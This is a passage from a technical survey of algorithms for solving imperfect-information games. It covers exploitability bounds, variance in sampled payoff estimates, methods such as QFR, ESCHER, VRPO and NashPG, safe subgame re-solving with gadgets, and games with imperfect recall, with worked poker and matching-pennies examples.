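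The method was tested on 64 variants of Leduc poker in which tied players lose part of their bets, so the games are not zero-sum. For each game, the policy with the lowest bound was chosen from the outputs of 16 solvers. The chosen policy had a deviation gain of at most 0.00001 in 57 of the 64 games, and choosing by exact evaluation also met that threshold in 57 games. The bound was usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true gain. It saves only a modest amount of computation in these games, because its tighter version takes about as long to compute as an exact evaluation. Both versions also need records for every terminal history, so they do not help with games too large to traverse.

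### Lower bounds from a limited set of opponents

In a game too large to traverse, an evaluator can still search for a policy that beats the one under test. Any such policy gives a lower bound on the tested policy's exploitability. If the search finds nothing, the tested policy may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

This limitation is explicit in double oracle methods, which keep a growing collection of policies for each player, solve the game restricted to those collections, and add new best responses. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) distinguishes restricted exploitability, which considers only deviations to policies already in the collections, from exploitability in the full game. Restricted exploitability can never exceed full exploitability. For example, suppose that in the small game Player 1 always enters and calls, and Player 2 bluffs with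 every weak hand. If each collection contains only the player's current policy, restricted exploitability is 0, while the true sum of deviation gains is 3/4.

Wang and colleagues prove that restricted exploitability falls in proportion to √(k/T), where k is the size of the larger collection and T is the number of rounds, as long as the cost of adding policies grows no faster than k. This bound covers only the policies found so far. Bounding exploitability in the full game still requires an exact best response over all policies. In the largest games, the method has to use a trained approximation instead, which may miss the most damaging opponent.

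## Estimating values when some histories are rarely reached

Computing exact values requires a pass through the whole game tree. When the game is too large for that, a program has to estimate the values by playing many times and recording the payoffs. It then gets little data about rarely reached information sets, so some of its estimates are extremely noisy.

### What a sampled payoff estimates

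Suppose that in the small game Player 2 bluffs with every weak hand, while Player 1 enters once in a thousand games and always calls. After every game, Player 1 records the payoff if play reached the bet and 0 otherwise. The average of these records estimates the trajectory value of calling, because play reaches each history with its full reach probability. To estimate the counterfactual value, Player 1 has to divide each payoff by its own reach, 0.001.

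| Value of calling | Record when play reaches the bet | Record otherwise | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 2 or −2 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Counterfactual | 2,000 or −2,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 2 or −2 | None | 1 |

The counterfactual records are correct on average, but 999 games in 1,000 give 0 and the remaining one gives a number a thousand times larger than any payoff. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 400,000 games, whereas 300 would be enough if Player 1 always entered.

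Without the division, estimating the conditional value still takes 300 visits to the bet, or about 300,000 games, and the trajectory estimate has the same relative error as the counterfactual one. But the individual records stay within the range of the payoffs. Liu and colleagues consider this important for neural networks, because a very wide range of estimates makes training unstable.

The division uses only the player's own reach probability, so a set that is rarely reached because of chance or the opponent does not produce huge counterfactual records. However, if Player 1 called only some of the time, the estimate for calling would also have to be divided by the probability of calling. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* that, in games where each player acts once, the average squared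 estimate for an action is its average squared loss divided by the probability of playing it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

### Sampling with a different policy

Player 1 can collect data with one policy and use it to evaluate another. This is called importance sampling. If the other players use their current policies, each payoff is multiplied by

(own probability of the later actions under the current policy) / (own probability of the whole path under the sampling policy).

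If Player 1 enters half the time and calls half the time during sampling, the records for calling are 8 or −8, and the standard error after 1,500 games is 0.1.

Marc Lanctot and colleagues brought this technique to CFR in 2009 with Monte Carlo CFR. Its outcome sampling version plays one game per round and needs the division. External sampling draws random actions only for chance and the opponents and tries all of the player's own actions, so it doesn't need to divide by the player's own reach probability. But Masaka and colleagues point out that it needs a model of the game that can return to earlier positions, and it visits far more of the tree. Liu and colleagues estimate that in the board game Stratego, external sampling would visit more than 10^200 information sets per round, while a single game visits at most 4,000.

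Choosing actions uniformly at random works well in the small game but not in long ones. Suppose a player makes up to ten decisions in a row, each between stopping and continuing. A player who chooses uniformly reaches the tenth decision in one game out of 512 on average. A balanced exploration policy instead gives each action a probability proportional to the number of endings below it. Each of the eleven endings here then has probability 1/11, and the player reaches the tenth decision with probability 2/11. In general, under a balanced policy, the player's own contribution to the probability of reaching any ending is at least one divided by the number of the player's final sequences. Balanced OMD, the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, relies on such a policy. However, the player must know the shape of the tree, and most of the data comes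 from its largest branches, whether or not good players would go there.

Another remedy, implicit exploration, adds a small constant to the divisor. With a constant of 0.01, the divisor of 0.001 becomes 0.011, so the records for calling in the first example shrink from 2,000 to about 182. But this biases the estimate, which now averages 1/11 instead of 1. One can also subtract a predicted payoff, or baseline, from each record and add the baseline's expected contribution back separately. This reduces the variance, but Liu and colleagues note that the range of possible estimates stays large.

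### A fixed sampling policy

ESCHER, which Stephen McAleer and colleagues published in 2023, avoids the division. The player whose regrets are being updated samples actions with a fixed policy, while the opponent uses its current policy. A separately learned value function estimates what each action is worth at every history visited, so these estimates do not depend on which actions the player takes later.

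The fixed policy makes the division unnecessary because the player's own sampling reach of an information set is the same in every round. In the two earlier rounds, the counterfactual gains from calling were −0.25 and 0.425, which sum to 0.175. If Player 1 always samples by entering half the time, the expected records are −0.125 and 0.2125. Their sum is half the true sum, but regret matching gives the same policy because halving all the regrets doesn't change their proportions. If Player 1's sampling policy instead entered much less often in the second round, the records could wrongly favour folding, as the trajectory gains did earlier.

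Masaka and colleagues report that McAleer and colleagues got better results by sampling with a fixed policy than with the current policy plus some random actions. Liu and colleagues object that a fixed policy wastes games on parts of the tree that the current policies rarely reach. Errors in the learned value function also enter the regrets directly, and the convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

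### QFR

Liu and colleagues designed Q-function based regret minimization (QFR) to learn directly from trajectory values in two-player zero-sum games. In each round, both players play one game with their current policies and update only the information sets they reached. The update divides the payoff by the probability of the action taken, but not by the player's own reach probability.

Their proof starts from the equation

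counterfactual value = m × value used for learning.

The conversion factor m is 1 for counterfactual values, r_-i(I) for conditional values and 1/r_i(I) for trajectory values. The proof works for any of the three, provided m stays within fixed bounds and changes slowly from round to round.

The bounds come from requiring a minimum amount of exploration. The player must choose each action with at least γ₀ times its probability under a balanced policy. The player's own reach probability then never falls below some γ > 0, so m is at most 1/γ for trajectory values.

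To keep m stable, QFR uses learning rates that increase with depth. If Player 1's entry probability hardly changes while Player 1 learns how to answer a bet, all rounds get nearly the same weight, and the trajectory gains favour the same action as the counterfactual gains. The theorem therefore limits the learning rate at each earlier decision, by either player, to a small fraction of the rate at the current one. This could make learning very slow. If the fraction were 1/100, the learning rate at the first of five successive decisions would be 100 million times smaller than at the last.

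The method also needs a regulariser, a penalty that draws the policy towards equal probabilities and makes the solution unique. The usual "dilated" regulariser weights the penalty at each information set by the player's own reach probability alone. Sampled games visit the set with its full reach probability, so estimating that penalty from them would require dividing by others' reach. Liu and colleagues instead use a "bidilated" regulariser, which weights the penalty by full reach. The program can then add up the penalties at the sets it visits without dividing. Each player's payoff falls by the player's own penalties and rises by the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum.

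### What the QFR theorem guarantees

With learning rates of order 1/√T, the divergences between QFR's policies and the equilibrium of the modified game add up to about √T over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, with high probability. These divergences weight each information set by the player's own reach, as described earlier. The smallest divergence cannot exceed the average, so at least one policy is within about 1/√T of that equilibrium. This best-iterate guarantee does not identify which policy that is. Liu and colleagues suggest computing exploitability regularly to find it, but this requires the pass through the tree that sampling was meant to avoid.

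The regulariser adds exploitability in the original game in proportion to its strength, τ. Gradually reducing τ lowers this added exploitability but also loosens the bound, which contains 1/τ.

The constants depend heavily on minimum reach. Liu and colleagues show that γ is at least γ₀^D / |S|, where D is the largest number of actions by all players and chance in one game, and |S| is the number of information sets. For D = 5, |S| = 100 and γ₀ = 0.1, this lower bound is 10^−7. Each player's own reach is at least γ, so the probability of visiting an information set is at least γ² times the chance probability. The longest wait between visits can therefore be of order 1/γ², or 10^14 games. The final bound contains the square of this wait, 10^28. These are worst-case figures, but they make the theorem unusable for estimating how long to train.

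Liu and colleagues' experiments used the same learning rate at every information set, so they did not test the schedule that the proof needs. They ran QFR 100 times on each of four small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, four-sided liar's dice and a 2 × 2 version of Hex with hidden moves. QFR reached lower exploitability than outcome-sampling CFR and CFR+, Balanced OMD and magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a method that penalises distance from a fixed reference policy. It also beat Balanced FTRL, another method with balanced exploration, in every game except liar's dice, where QFR's exploitability was 0.174 and Balanced FTRL's 0.167. Liu and colleagues suggest that liar's dice may be too easy, since it takes fewer than 50 rounds to solve with exact values.

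The comparison probably favours QFR somewhat, because Liu and colleagues tuned its learning rate, penalty, exploration floor and type of regulariser, but tuned only the learning rate for the two balanced methods. They attribute QFR's lead over MMD to optimistic updates, which use the latest estimate as a forecast of the next one. But Masaka and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which optimistic methods failed to converge with sampled payoffs, because the forecasts contained the sampling noise. They leave open whether adding a penalty would fix this. QFR uses both optimistic updates and a penalty, so its results are encouraging, but they don't separate the effects of the two.

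### Noise from the penalty

Penalties at later decisions can add noise of their own, because a sampled game passes through only some of those decisions. Masaka and colleagues found a penalty that avoids this. With the reverse order of the KL divergence, the adjustment to the payoff of action a is proportional to

(ρ(a) − σ(a)) / σ(a),

where σ is the current policy and ρ the reference policy. Averaged over the current policy's own actions, this is Σ ρ(a) − Σ σ(a) = 1 − 1 = 0. Expected adjustments at later decisions are therefore always zero, and the program can leave them out instead of sampling them. The usual order of the divergence does not have this property.

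To isolate the effect, Masaka and colleagues chose penalty strengths that gave both versions the same exploitability in Kuhn poker when the program used the whole tree. In sampled games, the two versions did about equally well with a weak penalty, but with the strongest one the reverse order had clearly lower exploitability after 500,000 rounds. The adjustment still divides by σ(a), so it can become very large for an action to which the current policy gives almost no probability.

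### Policy gradients with neural networks

Recent work on larger games mostly trains neural networks with policy gradients. These methods raise the probability of actions with a positive estimated advantage and learn from games played with the current policies. Most build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in one update.

Fan and Farina found a source of noise in PPO's advantage estimates. In matching pennies, Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If Player 2 chooses each side half the time, choosing heads has an advantage of exactly 0, but an estimate that uses the full sampled outcome is 1 or −1, depending on Player 2's choice. The noise remains even if the program has the exact value of every position. In single-agent problems it usually fades as the policy settles on one action, but equilibrium policies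 in games with hidden information often keep randomizing.

Fan and Farina's remedy, Q-boosting, trains a network to estimate the value of each action at each history, using the hidden information available during training. Q-boosting then replaces the value of the next sampled action with the average over all actions the policy might take. In matching pennies, this estimate is 0 every time if the network's values are exact. They prove that a sufficiently accurate network gives a smaller average squared error than PPO's usual estimator with exact position values. If the network is inaccurate, its errors replace some of the sampling noise.

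Fan and Farina call PPO with this estimator VRPO. On hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex and on a version of liar's dice, its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of four tuned alternatives, with about 5% more computation. In the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, it beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 points per game, with a standard error of 0.004. Against the poker program Slumbot, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, which they do not call a decisive win. VRPO makes better use of the games it plays, but few of those games reach information sets that its policy avoids.

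*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes moving away from a reference policy. After a set number of updates, the current policy becomes the new reference, so the penalty does not permanently hold the policy away from equilibrium. Like QFR, NashPG weights the penalty at each information set by the set's full reach, because it estimates the penalty from sampled games. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting is a heuristic, since it changes with both players' policies.

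NashPG had low exploitability in the four games where Yu and colleagues could compute it exactly. It was clearly competitive with the other methods in all of these except Kuhn poker, where it was only comparable. In three larger games, it had a positive average payoff against all four other methods. It beat MMD by 0.111 ± 0.023 in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, but its margins of 0.008 ± 0.035 in liar's dice and 0.004 ± 0.007 in Battleship were too small to count as wins. Yu and colleagues also used PPO within R-NaD, an older method that resets its reference in the same way. With PPO, R-NaD performed worse in the smallest games but nearly matched NashPG in larger ones, so PPO seems to account for much of NashPG's advantage there.

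Learning a model of the game is another way to avoid importance sampling. *NashDreamer* describes how players can collect real data with highly exploratory policies and then train in simulated games played with their current policies, which removes the need to correct for the difference between the two sets of policies. The experiments did not test this advantage, because they kept the correction for a fair comparison with a method that needs it. A policy trained this way also depends on how accurately the model has learned the rare histories.

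### Which strategies the guarantees cover

By Kuhn's theorem, a convergence proof for mixed strategies also shows that equivalent policies exist. But an algorithm that stores a probability for every complete plan quickly becomes impractical, so it matters which kind of strategy a proof uses.

| Method | Data | What converges | Strategies in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| QFR | Sampled games | The best policy of the run, to the equilibrium of a modified game | Policies, with distance measured in realization weights |
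| Log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues | Sampled games | The latest policy | Mixed strategies in one-shot games, realization weights in extensive-form games |
| Iterative MMD, the basis of NashPG | Exact values | The latest strategy | Mixtures of complete plans |
| NashPG | Sampled games | No guarantee | None |
| VRPO | Sampled games | No general guarantee with neural networks | None |

Yu and colleagues prove that each round of iterative MMD brings the mixed strategies strictly closer to equilibrium. NashPG loses this guarantee because it replaces mixed strategies with policies and stops each round early. It also uses an entropy-based penalty, and with that penalty the theorem would need an equilibrium that gives every plan a positive probability. Even the small game has no such equilibrium, since Player 1 never stays out in equilibrium.

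Fiegel and colleagues guarantee that, with high probability, the policies in every round t have an exploitability of at most about t^(−1/4). Their method penalises small probabilities with a log-barrier, the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which limits the effect of huge loss estimates. Suppose an action with probability 0.001 has a loss of 1, so its estimated loss is 1,000, and the learning rate is 0.01. Ignoring the penalty term and the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to 1, an update based on entropy multiplies the action's probability by e^(−10), or about 0.00005, while an update based on the log-barrier lowers it by only 1%.

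Fiegel and colleagues first showed that no method can guarantee that the latest policies converge faster than t^(−1/4) if the players do not know the game and cannot tell each other their actions. Average policies can converge at a rate of t^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes sixteen times as many games for the latest policy and four times as many for the average. In later work, they extend their t^(−1/4) rate to extensive-form games with perfect recall by using a dilated version of the log-barrier. They do not calculate the constants, which they expect to be large in theory but reasonable in practice.

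## Re-solving part of a game with fixed weights

A single match visits only a tiny part of a large game. Many programs therefore compute a rough policy, called a blueprint, for the whole game in advance. During play, they refine it for the part they have reached, called a subgame. This is easy in chess, where the best move in a position does not depend on how the players got there. With hidden information, the program must also decide how to weight the subgame's possible starting histories. The obvious choice is to fix the weights at the blueprint's reach probabilities and solve the subgame as if chance had picked the starting history. Researchers call this unsafe or Bayesian subgame solving.

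### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose the blueprint is the equilibrium of the small game. After a bet, the reach probabilities are 1/4 for a strong hand and 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12 for a weak one, so Player 1's beliefs are 3/4 and 1/4. With these weights, calling has an expected payoff of 3/4 × (−2) + 1/4 × 2 = −1, the same as folding. Every calling rate is therefore optimal in the subgame, and a solver may return "always fold". But Player 2 can respond by betting every weak hand. Player 1 still enters and gets −1, which is 4/3 below the value of the game.

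The solver treats Player 2's bluffing rate as fixed, like the probabilities of the deal, although Player 2 can change it. Assuming a rate slightly below 1/9 does not improve the result, because always folding is then the only solution.

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, illustrate the same problem with a modified game of matching pennies. Player 1 wins 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 2/3. If Player 2's strategy is fixed at that probability, heads and tails each earn Player 1 an average of 2/3, so always choosing heads counts as optimal. But if Player 1 always chooses heads, Player 2 can choose tails and Player 1 wins nothing.

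*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, by Burch, Johanson and Bowling, measures how exploitable a policy becomes when part of Leduc poker is re-solved with fixed weights. They took an almost exact equilibrium, discarded its strategy after the first betting round and re-solved that part of the game. As the solver ran longer, the exploitability of the combined policy levelled off at about 0.08 chips per hand instead of approaching zero.

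### Letting the opponent choose

Burch, Johanson and Bowling's fix weights the starting histories only by the reach of chance and the re-solving player, leaving out the opponent's earlier actions. At each of its information sets at the start of the subgame, the opponent then chooses between entering the subgame and leaving with a fixed payoff, which is the most it could get from that information set against the blueprint. Researchers call the added choices a gadget and the modified subgame a gadget game.

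For the small game with the equilibrium blueprint, the gadget game looks like this, with payoffs to Player 2:

| Player 2's hand | Weight | Payoff for leaving | Payoff for entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1/4 | 5/3 | 1 + c |
| Weak | 3/4 | −1 | 1 − 3c |

Player 2 gains by entering with strong hands if Player 1 calls more than two-thirds of bets, and with weak hands if Player 1 calls less often. The only solution is c = 2/3, so the gadget recovers the calling rate that was lost by fixing the weights.

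In general, the re-solved policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. The proof has four steps:

1. If the re-solving player keeps to the blueprint, entering never pays the opponent more than leaving. The opponent can also secure the fixed payoffs by always leaving, so these payoffs determine the value of the gadget game.
2. In an exact solution, entering therefore cannot pay more than leaving at any of the opponent's starting information sets. If it did at one set, the opponent could enter there, leave everywhere else and earn more than the value.
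3. These limits hold however the opponent played earlier, because counterfactual values leave out the opponent's own reach.
4. Now work backwards through the opponent's earlier decisions. The re-solving player's policy outside the subgame has not changed, so actions that avoid the subgame are worth what they were before, and actions that lead to it are worth no more. The opponent's best response to the whole policy therefore earns no more than it did against the blueprint.

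### What the proof needs

The fixed payoffs have to be correct. If the payoff for leaving with a weak hand were 0 instead of −1, every calling rate from 1/3 to 2/3 would solve the gadget game, but Player 1 would be exploitable by 2/3 at a rate of 1/3.

The subgame must also contain every history consistent with public information. More precisely, if it contains a history, it must contain every history that at least one player cannot distinguish from it, and everything that can follow. In poker, a program must include hands it knows it does not hold, because the opponent cannot rule them out. If the subgame in the small game left out the strong hand, calling every bet would count as a solution.

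Finally, the proof assumes an exact solution. For an approximate one, Burch and colleagues show that exploitability rises by at most

(n − 1) · ε_S + ε_R,

where n is the number of the opponent's starting information sets, ε_S bounds the opponent's counterfactual regret at those sets under the original policies, and ε_R is the exploitability of the new solution in the gadget game. With ten starting sets, ε_S = 0.001 and ε_R = 0.002, the increase is at most 0.011.

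Such errors add up when a program re-solves several times in one match. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, bound the final exploitability by the sum of the solving errors and the errors in the opponent's estimated values. Each re-solve can supply the opponent values for the next because the gadget game preserves the opponent's counterfactual values, though not those of the re-solving player.

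In Leduc poker, the safe method brought exploitability towards zero at the expected rate of 1/√T and took about 0.1% longer than re-solving with fixed weights. Burch and colleagues also re-solved a flawed blueprint that was exploitable by 0.382 chips per hand. The safe method lowered this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while re-solving with fixed weights ended at 0.39. Re-solving with fixed weights did better by about 0.004 chips per hand in matches against the original blueprint, where its assumption about the opponent's earlier play was correct.

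### Safe but not always better

The theorem does not guarantee an improvement. In the small game, the only solution of the gadget game is the blueprint's calling rate, whatever that rate is. This is because Player 2's strong hands would gain if Player 1 called more often, and the weak hands would gain if Player 1 called less often. Even a blueprint that always folds, which has an exploitability of 4/3, would stay the same after re-solving. The gadget does not let Player 1 call more, even though doing so would lose a little against strong hands and gain much more against weak ones.

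In 2017, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a refinement that accounts for the opponent's earlier mistakes. It adds the amount the opponent lost by a mistake, called a "gift", to the opponent's fixed payoff. For example, if the blueprint calls every bet, a weak hand gets −2 by bluffing when it could have got −1 by checking. Adding the gift of 1 raises the fixed payoff for weak hands to −1, so Player 1 can safely use any calling rate between 2/3 and 1.

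In other games the gadget leaves too many solutions. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, add a "forfeit" action to matching pennies. Player 1 gets 1 for matching Player 2's hidden choice, 0 for failing to match and −1 for forfeiting. All three of these policies solve the gadget game built from the first:

| Player 1's policy | Payoff against heads | Payoff against tails | Exploitability |
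|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeit 1/2, heads 1/2 (the blueprint) | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |
| Heads 3/4, tails 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads 1/2, tails 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The max-margin gadget, a popular alternative, maximises the smallest improvement over the blueprint. It selects the second policy, which improves both payoffs by 3/4. But this measure carries over the blueprint's bias towards heads, so the gadget does not find the equilibrium.

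Kubíček and colleagues instead make the opponent enter the subgame with at least a tiny probability at every starting set, in proportion to the blueprint's reach. Forfeiting then lowers Player 1's expected payoff, so it is no longer a solution. However, if Player 2's blueprint chooses heads and tails equally often, any mixture of heads and tails remains a solution.

In tests on Goofspiel, Leduc poker and liar's dice, the method cut exploitability by more than half in some cases, compared with ordinary solutions of the same gadget games. Fixed weights did well with poor blueprints but got worse as the blueprints improved. The refined solutions performed about as well as fixed weights while remaining safe.

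### Subgames too large to list

In two-player Texas hold'em, at most about 1.6 million pairs of hands are consistent with public information. Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, is much harder. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that a single information set in that game can contain a billion histories, and a complete subgame can start from 10^18 histories.

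Knowledge-limited subgame solving keeps only histories close to the player's current information set. In its simplest form, it re-solves the player's policy at that set and later ones, and holds the policy elsewhere at the blueprint. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) proves that this can greatly increase exploitability. In the paper's example, chance shows Player 1 a number from 1 to N, and the players then play matching pennies, which Player 2 wins if the coins match. The number does not affect payoffs. Suppose N = 100 and the blueprint chooses heads with probability 0.52 at every number. When the solver re-solves any one number, it switches to tails there to offset the excess heads at the other 99. It does the same at every number, so Player 1 always chooses tails. With stakes of one unit, exploitability rises from 0.04 to 1.

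One remedy is to write each solution into the blueprint and use it only in later games, so that the opponent's play in a game cannot determine which part of that game's policy changes. Another remedy is to re-solve only at information sets that have no opponent information set in common. Even without either remedy, the method lowered exploitability in all the practical games that Zhang and Sandholm tested.

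Their later Fog of War program, Obscuro, also re-optimises its policy at neighbouring information sets instead of freezing it. The method can still discard relevant histories, so it has no general safety guarantee. But Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and reached superhuman strength.

### Re-solving with policy gradients

The methods described so far build the subgame explicitly. Kubicek and colleagues avoid this by continuing to train the blueprint's neural network on games sampled from the current situation. A second network generates possible starting histories, and a small temporary network makes the opponent's choice to enter or leave. An opponent who leaves receives their estimated value when both players follow the blueprint, instead of the best-response value that the safety theorem requires. Earlier researchers had found that this less conservative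 choice worked better in practice.

They also prove bounds for training without a gadget. The training penalises distance from a fixed reference policy, here the blueprint. Let ε be the sum of both players' exploitabilities under the reference policies, η the strength of the penalty and M the largest payoff in absolute value. At the solution of the penalised game, the players' divergences from the reference add up to at most ε/η, and the sum of their exploitabilities is at most

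ε + M · √(4ε/η).

A nearly optimal reference therefore limits how far the policy can move. But the guarantee is weak in practice, since the bound is about 0.65 when ε = 0.02, η = 0.2 and M = 1. And the bound applies to mixed strategies and realization weights, not to the action probabilities that the networks learn.

If training covers only a subgame with fixed weights, the bound holds only inside that subgame. The opponent's earlier actions are treated as chance moves, so ε excludes any gain the opponent could make by changing them. In the small game, suppose Player 1's blueprint calls with probability 2/3 and the solver uses a bluffing rate of 0.1 instead of 1/9. Calling then yields 0.077 less than folding. With η = 0.2, the penalised solution lowers the calling rate to about 0.58. Player 1's deviation gain inside the subgame falls from 0.051 to 0.044, but exploitability in the whole game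 rises from 0 to 0.18. This is still much better than having no penalty, in which case Player 1 would always fold and be exploitable by 4/3.

The experiments are consistent with this account. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the policy stayed near equilibrium when the reference was fixed, but drifted towards an exploitable best response when the reference moved with it. In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Battleship, every method improved weak blueprints, and the gadget helped most. But the gadget slightly increased exploitability with the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc poker. Kubicek and colleagues suspect this happened because the solver had too little time to converge and the sampled values were too noisy.

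In larger games they could not compute exploitability, so they compared results in matches, mainly against the blueprint, which received the same extra computing time. In Battleship, re-solving won more than 80% of these matches, and it also did better than the blueprint did against a random player and a strong rule-based player. Fixed weights often did better than the gadget in matches against the blueprint, although match results are a poor guide to exploitability.

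### Values where the search stops

Often even the subgame is too large to solve to the end. Chess programs stop at a certain depth and use a value function, which estimates how good each position is. With hidden information, a single history has no value of its own, because its value depends on how likely the other histories are. If Player 1's search in the small game stops at the bet, the correct values to Player 1 are:

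| Bluffing rate | Best answer | Value with a strong hand | Value with a weak hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Fold | −1 | −1 |
| Above 1/9 | Call | −2 | 2 |

When Player 2 bluffs more, the value of the strong-hand history changes too, although its own reach is the same as before.

Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues (2019) prove in *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* that the value function needs no inputs beyond the public situation and each player's own reach probability for every information set consistent with it. At the start of two-player Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible hands, so the function takes 2,652 reach probabilities instead of one number for each of 1.6 million pairs of hands. Leaving out part of the public situation can make the correct values impossible to determine. The function can return one value per information set,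 which is all that counterfactual regret minimisation needs.

The values must also be correct at information sets that a player currently avoids. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, two players play matching pennies, after which Player 1 can do nothing or give away 1,000 units. Suppose the values are based on Player 1 giving the units away after any choice that the current policy never makes. These values are correct at every information set that the current policies reach. But once Player 1 always chooses heads and Player 2 always chooses tails, the value of switching to tails is −999 for Player 1, who therefore stays with heads and loses every time. To prevent this, one can compute a best response at the sets that only the player's own policy rules out and use its values there.

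Even then, the correct values may not be unique. At a bluffing rate of exactly 1/9, every calling rate is optimal for Player 1, and each gives different values for Player 2's two hands. A neural network trained on such values therefore has no single target, though Kovařík and colleagues found that this caused no problems in practice. In their three test games, the depth-limited algorithm produced policies with low exploitability only when the value network was close to optimal.

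## When a player forgets

Suppose a player picks left or right, forgets the choice, and then picks again. The player earns 1 if the two picks match and 0 otherwise. If the player picks left with probability p the first time and q the second time, the expected payoff is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). At p = q = 1/2, the expected payoff is 1/2, and changing either probability alone leaves it at 1/2, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1.

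In the small game, Player 1 was in a similar position when staying out and planning to fold, but could find the improvement from the counterfactual advantage of calling. Here the counterfactual advantages are all zero. The second pick has one information set with two histories, "left" and "right", and the player's own reach is p for the first and 1 − p for the second. Nobody else acts, so others' reach is 1 for both. Weighted by others' reach, picking left is worth 1 + 0 and picking right is worth 0 + 1, whatever p is. Weighted by full reach, left is worth p and right is worth 1 − p. The two weightings therefore no longer rank the actions in the same order, and the player's beliefs depend on the player's own policy.

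The gain from a change of policy can still be split into a contribution from each history, but it can't be calculated separately for each information set. Compared with picking at random, picking left the second time is worth 1/2 more after "left" and 1/2 less after "right". These amounts cancel if both histories have a weight of 1. A player who switches to left both times reaches only the history "left", so the weights are 1 and 0, and the gain is 1 × 1/2 + 0 × (−1/2) = 1/2. To calculate this gain, the player has to know how the new policy plays at the first decision.

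### When planning ahead beats a policy

Now an opponent, Player 2, guesses a side without seeing either pick. Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 if the picks match and the guess is wrong, and otherwise nobody pays. Player 1 can toss a coin before the game to decide whether to pick left both times or right both times. This mixed strategy earns 1/2 on average, whatever Player 2 guesses.

A policy can guarantee only 1/4, at p = q = 1/2, because it earns (1 − p)(1 − q) against a guess of left and pq against a guess of right. Yet whatever Player 2 does, one of the two matching plans earns Player 1 at least 1/2. If Player 1 has to use a policy, the game therefore has no single value against which to measure exploitability.

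*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis, 2026) reproduces a two-player zero-sum game that Wichardt published in 2008, which has no equilibrium in policies. However often Player 2 guesses each side, Player 1's best response is to pick the same side both times. Player 2 would then guess that side, and Player 1 would want to switch.

Whether Player 1 may use the mixed strategy depends on what the game describes. Someone who forgets the first pick might forget the coin toss too. But if two partners on a team each make one of the picks, they can agree on a plan before play starts. Carminati and colleagues therefore use mixed strategies for teams that coordinate in advance and policies for teams that don't.

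### Merging information sets to save memory

Designers of game-playing programs often make players forget on purpose to save memory. CFR stores a regret for every action at every information set, so merging sets leaves fewer regrets to store. Kroer and Sandholm (2018) write in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* that the winning no-limit programs in the annual computer poker competition had used games simplified this way for several years.

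The theorem that bounds total regret by the regrets at individual information sets requires perfect recall. In a merged set, the regret for an action is the sum of its regrets at the original sets, so a positive regret at one can cancel a negative regret at another. In the matching game, the regrets for picking left after "left" and after "right" are equal and opposite in every round, so CFR always picks both sides equally often at the second decision, and its average regret stays at 1/2.

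Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues (2012), in *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall*, identified a class of games in which this cancellation can't happen. They call a game well-formed if, for any two original sets merged into one, the endings below them can be paired so that:

- the payoffs in each pair are equal up to a constant factor
- the chance probabilities are equal up to a constant factor
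- the other players pass through the same information sets and take the same actions on both paths
- the forgetful player does too, from the merged set onwards.

The regrets at the original sets are then proportional to each other and have the same sign, so low regret at the merged set means low regret at each original set.

Lanctot and colleagues' main example is die-roll poker. Each of two players rolls a private die before each of two betting rounds, and the higher total wins. In the simplified version, players in the second round remember only their total, so a 1 followed by a 5 looks the same as a 4 followed by a 2. Nothing later in the game depends on which rolls made up the total. This simplification reduces the number of regrets to store from 2,610 to 860. They prove that the earlier CFR bound on average regret still holds in the full game, and that it becomes tighter because it uses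 the smaller number of merged sets.

If the payoffs are only roughly proportional, the bound gains a term that does not shrink with more rounds. The experiments added a bonus for an even second roll, which players who remember only the total can't take into account. Larger bonuses led to more regret, but the regret stayed far below the bound.

CFR also worked fairly well in some games that the theory does not cover. In Bluff, a version of liar's dice, remembering only the last eight bids saved 85% of the memory and raised regret very little. In tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, forgetting the order of one's successful moves saved 87%, but regret stopped falling towards zero.

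Such shortcuts are not guaranteed to be harmless. Lanctot and colleagues give a zero-sum game in which CFR converges on ending play immediately for a payoff of 0. Player 1 could instead earn up to 1/4 per round by playing on from one of two opening sets and then choosing correctly at a later, merged set. After one opening set the correct action at the merged set is left, and after the other it is right, so the regrets cancel. The game fails only one condition for being well-formed, the one about the other players, because Player 2 can tell the merged histories apart.

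### Bounding the cost of a merger

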